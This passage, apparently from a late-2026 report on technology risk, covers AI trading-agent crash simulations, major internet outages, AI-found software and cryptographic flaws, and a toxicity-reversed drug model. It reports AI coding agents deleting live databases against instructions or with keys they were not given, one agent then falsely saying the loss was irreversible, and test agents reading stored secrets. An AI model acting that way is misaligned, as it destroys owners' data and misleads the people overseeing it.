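| Agents that freeze automatically after a sudden fall | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The two controls in the bottom rows act without input from the language model. Their effect depends on what they do as much as how fast they act. When a *stop-loss*, which sells automatically after a set loss, replaced the rule to stop trading, 400 of 450 shocks led to price falls of more than half. Each sale lowered the price enough to trigger more sales. Stop-loss orders from ordinary investors also added to the selling in 2010.

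Limit Up-Limit Down did not trigger in any of 300 runs with the false report. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, and the five-minute average that sets the price band fell along with the price. In the outside crash, the mechanism did trigger, and with 400 DeepSeek agents it reduced the fall from 17.3 to 12.9 percent.

The simulation does not reliably show how many agents it would take to cause a crash. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and each agent has $30,000 in it, probably more than most small investors would entrust to an agent for a single stock. The researchers also based the agents' behaviour on only nine answers per situation. When they allowed for this small sample, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the selling program into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The response to the false report is much more certain.

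### Agents trading real money

In May 2026, Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents. By 29 September, more than 150,000 had opened accounts for this purpose, according to Robinhood (2026). That day the company announced its own agents for its other customers. Millions of users will be able to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Roberts reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026).

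Agents perform nearly 30 million actions a day on Robinhood, according to *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article by Bu (卜) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That is about 200 a day per account, so most are probably requests for information rather than trades. The figure does not show how much money the agents control.

Robinhood's safeguards address some of the gaps in the academic designs. An agent can spend only the money in a separate account, customers can limit the size of trades, and by default they must approve each one. Required approval would prevent most of the simulated crashes, because few people would approve a sale within four minutes. But Robinhood plans to let agents follow a strategy while the customer sleeps, when the customer can't approve each trade.

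Bu lists only three models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Luna is free until the end of the year, which gives customers a reason to pick the same one.

### Whether existing brakes are enough

Many people worry that AI will make markets faster and more uniform. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about agents that trade alike. Wang and Saxena also cite a Bank of England warning that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

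A language model that takes minutes to act is much slower than high-frequency traders, who act in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, but faster than the small investors it replaces, who may not see the news until the evening. Faster models would make crashes worse. When the simulated DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the outside crash deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 percent.

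The stronger concern is that agents will trade alike, because thousands of customers may use the same model and read the same news. The three models that Wang and Saxena tested reacted alike to the false report but differently to falling prices, so a variety of models may protect a market against some shocks but not others.

Supporters of the existing system can point to its record. In 2010, prices recovered within about 20 minutes, before most of the current safeguards existed. After Knight's accident, SEC chair Mary Schapiro credited the new circuit breakers and cancellation rules with limiting the damage, as the law firm CMS reports in *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). She was judging her own agency's reforms, but the accident cost Knight far more than it cost anyone else.

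These brakes respond only to extreme prices or faulty orders. A customer who sells 300 shares breaks no limit, even if thousands of others are selling the same stock at the same moment. A broker that runs many agents could notice the pattern and pause them all, much like the automatic freeze in the simulation. This would cause little disruption now, while agents are a small part of the market. If they became a large share of the buyers, pausing them together could repeat the mistake of 2010. The simulation cannot show whether this would happen, because it includes investors who always buy when the price is low.

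Existing safeguards are probably enough to keep today's agents from doing lasting damage to the stock market as a whole, but they protect the agents' owners less. In the simulation, the price recovered within minutes of the false report, but investors with 400 agents lost an average of 5.2 percent of their holdings because the agents had sold near the bottom. An exchange would probably not cancel those sales, since the prices were low but not absurd.

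### Transfers that nobody can cancel

Halting a market or cancelling a trade requires an operator with the power to do it. A *blockchain* is a record of who owns what, which many computers maintain jointly without a central operator. Once they confirm a transfer of cryptocurrency, normally only the recipient can send the money back, although some companies that issue digital tokens can freeze them. In 2016, after weeks of argument, most of the people running the Ethereum blockchain agreed to rewrite its record to return money stolen from an investment fund called The DAO. A minority refused and kept the old record going as a separate currency.

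*Smart contracts* control much of the money on blockchains. These are programs that hold funds and pay them out according to their code. A flaw in the code can let an attacker withdraw funds in a way the program accepts as valid.

In December 2025, Anthropic published tests of ten AI models on 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited in earlier years. In simulated copies of the blockchains, the models together produced working attacks on about half of the contracts. Some of those attacks may have been in the models' training data, so a second test is more informative. Two models searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, and each found two new flaws. The attacks would have earned about $3,700, and running the cheaper of the two models cost about $3,500.

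So a thief would barely have made a profit, but those models are now a year old. The owner of a contract can run the same search before putting money into it. Fixing a flaw afterwards may be impossible, because many smart contracts cannot be changed once they are on the blockchain. Anyone can also read their code to look for flaws.

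## Internet outages, AI agents with production access and the rush to patch

A stock exchange can halt all its trading at once and cancel some of the trades afterwards. Nobody has that power over the internet, which consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Because they are separate, most keep running when one fails. But they rely on some of the same components, and a fault in one of those can stop thousands of companies within minutes.

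### How one fault spreads

When someone visits a website, the *domain name system* (DNS) first translates the site's name into the numerical address of a machine. If the record for that name is empty, browsers can't find the machine, even if it is working.

Traffic then needs a path to that address. Networks announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and devices called routers use these announcements to choose a path. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command at Facebook cut the links between its data centres. Its DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they automatically withdrew their announcements, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. Engineers also lost remote access, so they had to go to the data centres in person.

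Companies also share suppliers. Many rent computers and databases from Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of running their own. Many also install the same software, which its maker can update on millions of machines at once. Automatic updates spread mistakes as quickly as they close security holes.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors companies' computers for signs of an attack. At 4.09 a.m. UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a small file describing new attack techniques to look for, and machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million machines crashed, an average of over 100,000 for each minute the file was available.

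CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a new detection feature whose definition listed 21 inputs, while the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier file accepted anything in the 21st field. The file of 19 July was the first to need an actual value there. The program tried to read that value from beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

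CrowdStrike released new versions of the program itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company treated files like this one as configuration data and skipped the stages, sending them out quickly to keep up with attackers.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not fix those that already had it. CrowdStrike's program loads early in startup to catch attacks that begin then. Many machines therefore crashed again before they could download a correction, and someone had to start each of them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8 million machines would take 2 million hours. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99 percent of the usual number of machines were online.

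No AI agent was involved in the CrowdStrike outage. The company's product contains AI models, but the faulty file belonged to a separate set of detection rules.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and databases from groups of data centres called regions. On the night of 19 October 2025, its region in northern Virginia lost the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's own services also use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened and gives all times in Pacific time.

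One program regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, apply the plans. That night, one copy was unusually slow. While it was still applying an old plan, another copy finished applying a much newer one and began deleting outdated plans. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because it had checked that its plan was current only at the start. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This left the record empty, and none of the three copies could repair it.

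The failure began at 11.48 p.m. Engineers traced it to DNS in 50 minutes and restored the record by 2.25 a.m. But AWS did not fully recover until 2.20 p.m., almost 12 hours later, because the database outage had disrupted other systems.

One AWS system manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. It keeps a short-term lease on each server, and many leases expired during the outage because renewing them required the DynamoDB database. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new work and restarted selected machines, which restored the leases by 5.28 a.m.

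A backlog of network settings then left new virtual machines without working connections when they started. An automatic health check wrongly registered the delay as a failure, and repeatedly removed working equipment and put it back. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9.36 a.m.

AWS does not say how many customers were affected. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) names ChatGPT, Disney+, Snapchat and Venmo among the services that users lost. Virtual machines already running stayed up, and AWS reports failed requests and delays but no loss of stored data.

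Customers outside Virginia were only partly protected. For about an hour and a half, users of another AWS database in every region could not log in with one common type of credential, because a defect sent the credential check through Virginia. The support centre had switched to another region as designed, but the account lookup system returned invalid answers and locked legitimate users out of support.

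The programs that conflicted were automation following fixed rules, not AI agents. The outage fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident well, since a delay, a clean-up and a safety check combined in a way nobody had foreseen. CrowdStrike's failure fits less well, because one test with a real value in the 21st field would have revealed the fault.

### AI agents that deleted live data

On a much smaller scale, AI agents have also damaged *production systems*, the live systems a business and its customers depend on. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

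The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed. He recovered the data by restoring the database to an earlier state. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He promised to separate live databases from those used for development, and to add a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

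In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS the previous December. According to unnamed employees, engineers let Kiro make changes to a live system, and it chose to delete and recreate the whole environment.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said an engineer's account had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a person typing commands. The interruption affected only a service that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon disputed the blame more than the sequence of events. Excessive permissions explain how Kiro could delete a live environment, but not why it chose to do so. Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to production systems.

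A larger failure followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site was down for about six hours. The *Financial Times* reported on an internal note that listed changes assisted by generative AI among the factors in a run of incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. Public information does not show how much the tools contributed, so the outage is weak evidence that agents are already causing large failures.

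The evidence is clearer in a smaller case from April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted his company's live database in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when it ran into a login problem. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. The hosting company, Railway, kept the backups on the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. Railway later recovered the data.

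People make the same kind of mistake. In January 2023 a contractor working for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronise a live database with its backup. The database supplied safety notices to pilots, and its failure halted departures nationwide, according to CNN's *FAA says unintentionally deleted files are to blame for nationwide ground stop*. This did far more damage than the deletions at Replit and PocketOS because the contractor had access to a more important system. Companies that give agents similar access should expect similar accidents, possibly more often, since agents work faster and in greater numbers than contractors.

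### More flaws found than fixed

AI models are also finding flaws in the software that all these organisations share. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck cited in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

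Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who teaches cybersecurity, writes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026) that the company fixed nearly 1,100 in November.

Smaller software makers find it harder to keep up. Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing uses Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, publishes a ledger of what its models have found. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). That is about 4 percent fixed. The true share may be higher, because a maintainer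 can repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Even so, a long list of known but unrepaired flaws would be useful to an attacker.

VulnCheck's figures also provide the best reason for calm, because the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent and most of the new discoveries have not led to attacks. But the total number of recorded flaws doubled, so the number exploited doubled too. At 1.4 percent, 100,000 recorded flaws means 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. If attackers' capacity had stayed the same while defenders found twice as many flaws, the share would have halved. The 1.4 percent figure also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, and attackers have had little time to exploit the most recently recorded flaws.

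Publishing a patch also puts everyone who has not installed it in more danger, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program can work out what the flaw was. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers now use AI to do this.

In the autumn of 2026, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, the scripting language that runs most of the world's websites. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to patch immediately or go offline. Goldstein notes that attackers were exploiting the flaws within days. When he ran technology for the city of Chicago, he routinely waited for others to discover whether patches broke anything, but he believes companies no longer have time for that.

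Installing more patches raises the risk of a failure. Suppose each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important. A company that installs 100 patches in a month has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. With 1,400 patches, the chance is about 75 percent. The real increase is smaller because no company runs every product that Microsoft repairs, but a company that cuts testing to save time makes each patch more likely to break something.

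### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, seven well-known organisations had technical failures within a week. The first was at Microsoft, on 11 November according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, but on 12 November according to Microsoft's report.

| Organisation | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load |
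| FAA | 13 November | A new router that flooded the network |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | A system outage |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | A technical issue |
| NSA | 17 November | Maintenance, which a senior official linked to patching |

Microsoft's failure resembled the one at AWS. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the defect to an update made four months earlier. According to Microsoft's incident report (2026), the defect surfaced only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. The company considers that combination normal. Servers stopped responding, and the disruption spread as the system automatically redistributed their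 traffic. A containment system meant to limit the damage also failed, according to *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026). The outage reached 74 countries, and email was down for almost 24 hours. No email was lost, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

The FAA's trouble began in El Dorado, Arkansas, where technicians tried and failed to install a router on 21 October, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). They returned on 13 November and went ahead even though a flaw in the fibre-optic line was stopping the router from configuring itself. The router then made 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, so the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four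 hours. It was the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Estimates of the cancellations range from 16,000 in AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas* to nearly 20,000 in Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers* (2026).

Everyone involved accepts that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network, but they disagree about who was at fault. The FAA's head blames a bad installation, which ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes as a preliminary finding. The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the FAA had not confirmed when CNN's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026) came out on 30 November. In ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026), the transportation secretary blamed old equipment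 and asked Congress for billions of dollars to replace it. Each explanation suits the person giving it, but they may all be partly right, since a bad installation can set off a flood of messages that old equipment can't handle.

The US government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them, although many people suspected something larger. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI or agents. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the run of failures set off panic buying. An unnamed source told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that an intruder had broken into an unclassified CIA system, but nobody has publicly linked that attack to the outages.

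The NSA's failure is the only one that an official has tied to AI, and only indirectly. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after staff installed the PHP patches. The NSA, which had told everyone else to patch at once, apparently lost an internal classified network as a result of its own patching. Its public statement mentioned only scheduled maintenance.

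Seven failures in a week can happen without a common cause. If outages like these happened at random, twice a week on average, a week with seven or more would occur about once every four years. Journalists and the public were also paying more attention by then, so even trouble signing in to Marriott's website became national news, which would hardly have happened a week earlier.

### Undoing a bad change

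In a *staged rollout*, a software maker sends an update to a small group of machines, watches for problems, and sends it to more if none appear. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of its customers' machines and waited an hour, the faulty file would have reached about 80,000 machines instead of 8 million. After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted staged rollouts for these files and gave customers more control over when to install them.

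This method also addresses much of Goldstein's worry. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines almost as soon as they loaded it, so a trial of an hour or two would have caught the fault. If attackers need days to exploit a new flaw, companies still have time for short trials. If attackers need only hours, as the European Systemic Risk Board estimates, the choice is harder, and a company may do better to take an exposed system offline while it tests the patch.

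Short trials miss faults that lie dormant. Microsoft's defect went unnoticed for four months and caused trouble only when three ordinary conditions coincided. A trial of a few hours would have found it only if testers had recreated those conditions.

*Rollback* means returning a system to its last working version, which is possible only if that version still exists and the system can load it. CrowdStrike rolled back its file in 78 minutes, but the crashed machines could not receive the correction. At AWS, the automatic clean-up had deleted the plan in use and left the system unable to apply another, so people had to repair it by hand. A rollback also reverses only the original fault. AWS fixed that fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage's total length.

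*Limited permissions* give each person, program or agent only the access it needs for its task. Lemkin had relied on an instruction to protect his database. Instructions help, as the tests on Mythos 5 showed, but only if the model follows them. An agent without permission to delete the live database cannot delete it, even if it tries. For the few jobs that require deletion, a company can require a second person's approval, or keep the deleted data for several days before erasing it.

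The last protection is an *offline backup*, a copy that no account on the live system can change. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted. A copy stored with a different company under a separate login would have survived, though PocketOS would still have lost whatever its customers had entered since that copy was made.

### Whether a global outage could be permanent

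People could repair the machines stopped by the CrowdStrike, AWS, Microsoft and FAA failures mainly because the failures destroyed little of what was on them. The variety of systems limited how far each failure spread. CrowdStrike's file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and Microsoft estimated that it affected less than 1 percent of Windows machines. AWS's other regions mostly kept working.

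Because the internet runs on such varied systems, a global outage would require either several failures at once or a flaw in something nearly everyone uses. A flaw in PHP or Java, two widely used programming languages, would come closest to causing one. AI found serious flaws in both in the autumn of 2026. An attacker who used such a flaw to switch servers off would cause an enormous outage, but the servers would start again once their owners installed a patch.

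Restarting the internet could take much longer than past outages suggest. Facebook's engineers lost their remote access, and AWS had to repair some of its own internal tools before it could repair anything else. In a wider failure, one company's engineers might need a second company's cloud service, which might not work until a third company restored its network. No one has had to restart the internet after such a failure, so any estimate of days or weeks is a guess.

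As with banks, data would be permanently lost only where the attacker also erased the backups, so the internet would not lose all its data. Repairing damage to the built-in software that starts a computer would take longer than restoring erased files, because owners might have to replace parts on millions of machines.

The network would very probably come back after a long outage, but hospital patients could die in the meantime, and emergency services might be unable to take calls or send ambulances. The main reason to prepare is therefore to help people manage until it returns. A hospital with printed medication lists and staff who have practised working on paper can go on treating patients for days.

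## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

Most of the flaws that companies rushed to patch in 2026 were programming mistakes. That year, AI models also began to find weaknesses in *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A mathematical weakness is present even in flawless code, so the lasting fix is usually to replace the method. Some of the harm from a break would remain even after everyone had switched.

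### What encryption and signatures protect

*Encryption* scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A *digital signature* is a number attached to a message that proves the holder of a secret key approved the message and nobody has changed it since. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key should be able to produce it.

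A web browser checks a digital signature to confirm that it has reached the real website and then encrypts the traffic, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains. The only sign of this that most people see is the small padlock that the cryptographer Ben-Sasson describes in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). Banks use the same tools so that a thief on the network cannot read a transfer or change the recipient. Phones and computers check the maker's signature before they install an update. Someone who could forge signatures might impersonate a bank's website with the padlock showing, or send malicious software to millions of machines as a genuine update.

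These systems belong to different companies but rely on a few shared schemes. One of them, RSA, dates from 1977. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that RSA works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while working out the primes from their product is very difficult. Nobody has proved that it must be difficult. People trust RSA because decades of attempts have failed to find a fast method.

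A fast method of breaking RSA would endanger every bank, website and update system that relies on it at the same time, however well each had written its code. It would also hinder repairs, because engineers use signatures to check that replacement software is genuine. A bank reinstalling all its software on wiped machines would have the same problem.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is an experimental signature scheme from an international team that included Leiden researchers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The team designed it to resist *quantum computers*, which could break RSA and most other signature schemes in use today if engineers can build them large enough. The US standards agency, NIST, was considering HAWK as one of several new *post-quantum* schemes.

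HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the model did not specialise in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped it organise its work.

Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding. They withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). They had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic showed it to them.

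The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength. A scheme has 128 bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. Halving that to 64 bits cuts the work to about 2^64 steps, which is far less than half. An attacker with 1,000 machines, each taking a billion steps a second, would need about 11 billion billion years for 2^128 steps but about seven months for 2^64.

The work needed to attack the smallest test version of HAWK fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the lost strength by doubling the key size, but that would have removed many of HAWK's advantages over its rivals.

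Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one at risk, and it does not affect the other post-quantum candidates. It was also easy to confirm, since anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys, as the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers needed nearly a month to confirm that the AES attack was correct. The full version of AES is unaffected.

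### Older RSA keys

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old size that most systems have stopped using. Its AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to forge signatures and a way to factor keys that each take less computation than earlier methods, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against both.

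Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки*, finds that the attack reduces the computing needed by a factor of 3.5 but still takes about four billion requests for a single forgery. At 1,000 requests a second, that would take 46 days, during which the target's owner could notice the traffic.

In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit RSA number, the second record in 16 days. Ivezic explains that ordinary computers still cannot break 2048-bit RSA. The findings are still a good reason to retire the remaining 1024-bit keys.

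### The weaknesses that nobody has described

By late November, rumours were circulating that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the claim, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). America 2.0, which tracks the evidence in *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), had found no published method or demonstration by 29 November.

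On 2 December, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day, the NSA described a "significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) highlights this contrast.

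The two assessments can both be right. The NSA's notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), was also about quantum computers. In it, the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to read later, which seriously endangers long-lived secrets even if nobody can read them yet.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

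BagheeraAltered (2026) points out in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* that the companies also did not disclose which schemes are affected, how much an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

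Asking people to stop using the affected schemes makes it hard to keep those schemes secret. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, inferred from the NSA's advice that the problem probably lies in elliptic-curve schemes, a common alternative to RSA. Google Chrome will stop trusting one type of elliptic-curve key in March 2027, which fits his guess but does not confirm it.

### Harm that outlasts the repair

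An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once someone breaks the encryption scheme. Replacing the scheme protects only messages sent afterwards.

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's genetic test results in 2026 and switches to stronger encryption in 2027. An eavesdropper who recorded the message can break the old encryption by 2032. If the patient wanted the results to stay private until 2066, the eavesdropper can read them 34 years too early, and the switch doesn't help because the message was sent before it. A recorded card number matters much less because the card will have expired. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser therefore considers preparation important for records that must stay secret for decades, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026).

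Copying traffic does not alter the original, so the victim may never find out. The time to detection could be unlimited.

Breaking a signature scheme does less harm to past activity than breaking encryption. Someone who learns to forge a bank's signature in 2032 cannot change a payment the bank settled in 2026. HAWK only produces signatures, so even if banks had adopted it, the attack would have threatened their future transactions without exposing past secrets.

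A published method also cannot be withdrawn, because readers keep copies. A patch can soon make a software exploit useless, but a method for forging signatures stays useful until everyone has moved to a new scheme, which can take years. A method for decrypting messages stays useful even after that, because it still works on any messages that eavesdroppers recorded before the change.

### How long replacement takes

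*AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that NIST published its first post-quantum cryptography standards in 2024 and that governments have set deadlines for switching that run to 2035. Switching is slow because both ends of a connection have to support the new scheme, and a company first has to find every place where it uses the old one. Some older devices cannot be updated, so their owners will have to buy new ones.

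Several organisations now have much earlier dates:

| Organisation | Planned step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates | Offer quantum-resistant certificates | Early February 2027 |
| Chrome | Stop trusting one type of elliptic-curve key in certificates | 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish moving their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites | Finish its move, originally due in 2029 | 2027 |

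Website operators can protect new traffic sooner. Chrome and Mozilla recommend a hybrid method that combines an existing scheme with a post-quantum one, so an eavesdropper has to break both. This is sensible because AI may find flaws in the new schemes too. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on certain mathematical structures related to post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, judges that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten the systems in use today. Because of the same uncertainty, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to switch schemes quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one scheme.

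Bitcoin will be especially hard to repair. Its owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and The Rupture Brief notes that the two companies did not say whether the mathematics behind these signatures is affected. Bitcoin has no central operator who could cancel a forged transfer or move old coins to a safer scheme for their owners, and owners who have lost their keys cannot move the coins themselves.

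### Whether to pause the research

On 3 December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request for a pause but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was disputing these reports by 8 December. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement.

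The best argument for a pause is that nobody can take back an attack method once it is stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work. In July, OpenAI's own test agents read secrets stored on its network, which makes that fear somewhat more credible. If no one else is close to the same discoveries, a pause gives defenders time to replace weak schemes and leaves thieves less to take. A few months of research would be a small loss compared with a permanent leak.

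Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wants researchers to be cautious about disclosing weaknesses but not to stop looking for them. She supports closer coordination with security agencies and accepts that defenders may need time before details become public. But she argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. If well-meaning researchers slow down, their adversaries may find the same weakness first and keep it secret.

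Goldwasser also argues that people can trust a scheme only if it has withstood serious attempts to break it. She has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the HAWK case supports her argument. Before anyone depended on HAWK, the model found a weakness in it that human reviewers had missed.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking old cryptographic schemes, because the world is already replacing them. He makes an exception for the case where AI breaks all the alternatives too.

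Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser to defend their policy of continuing the tests and keeping the results secret. Their best argument is that they need to know what a model can do before they release it to customers. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claim that there is no immediate threat. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. A group of 21 cryptographers formed in late November to advise on disclosing such discoveries, and it could provide an outside check if the companies let it see the evidence.

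The value of a pause depends on how far behind everyone else is. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests others could too. According to the Bank of England's evidence, open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, though the gap may be wider here because the companies were testing unreleased models. Even a one-year lead would be short compared with replacement schedules that run to 2035. A pause could therefore help only if organisations used the time to replace their schemes much faster.

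The case for restraint is strongest once defenders know that a scheme is weak and have begun to abandon it. Making the attack easier to carry out would help them judge how fast to move, but it would also make the attack more valuable to a thief. Research on schemes that nobody uses yet carries much less risk of this kind, so there is little reason to slow it.

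## The drug-discovery model that designed nerve agents

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, reversed one preference in their drug-design software so that it favored toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, the software produced about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. They included VX, one of the deadliest *nerve agents*, which are poisons that stop the body from controlling its muscles. The researchers published a warning in March 2022 but withheld the list of molecules. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar decision a few years later, when they disclosed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography but kept their methods secret.

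### A question from Switzerland

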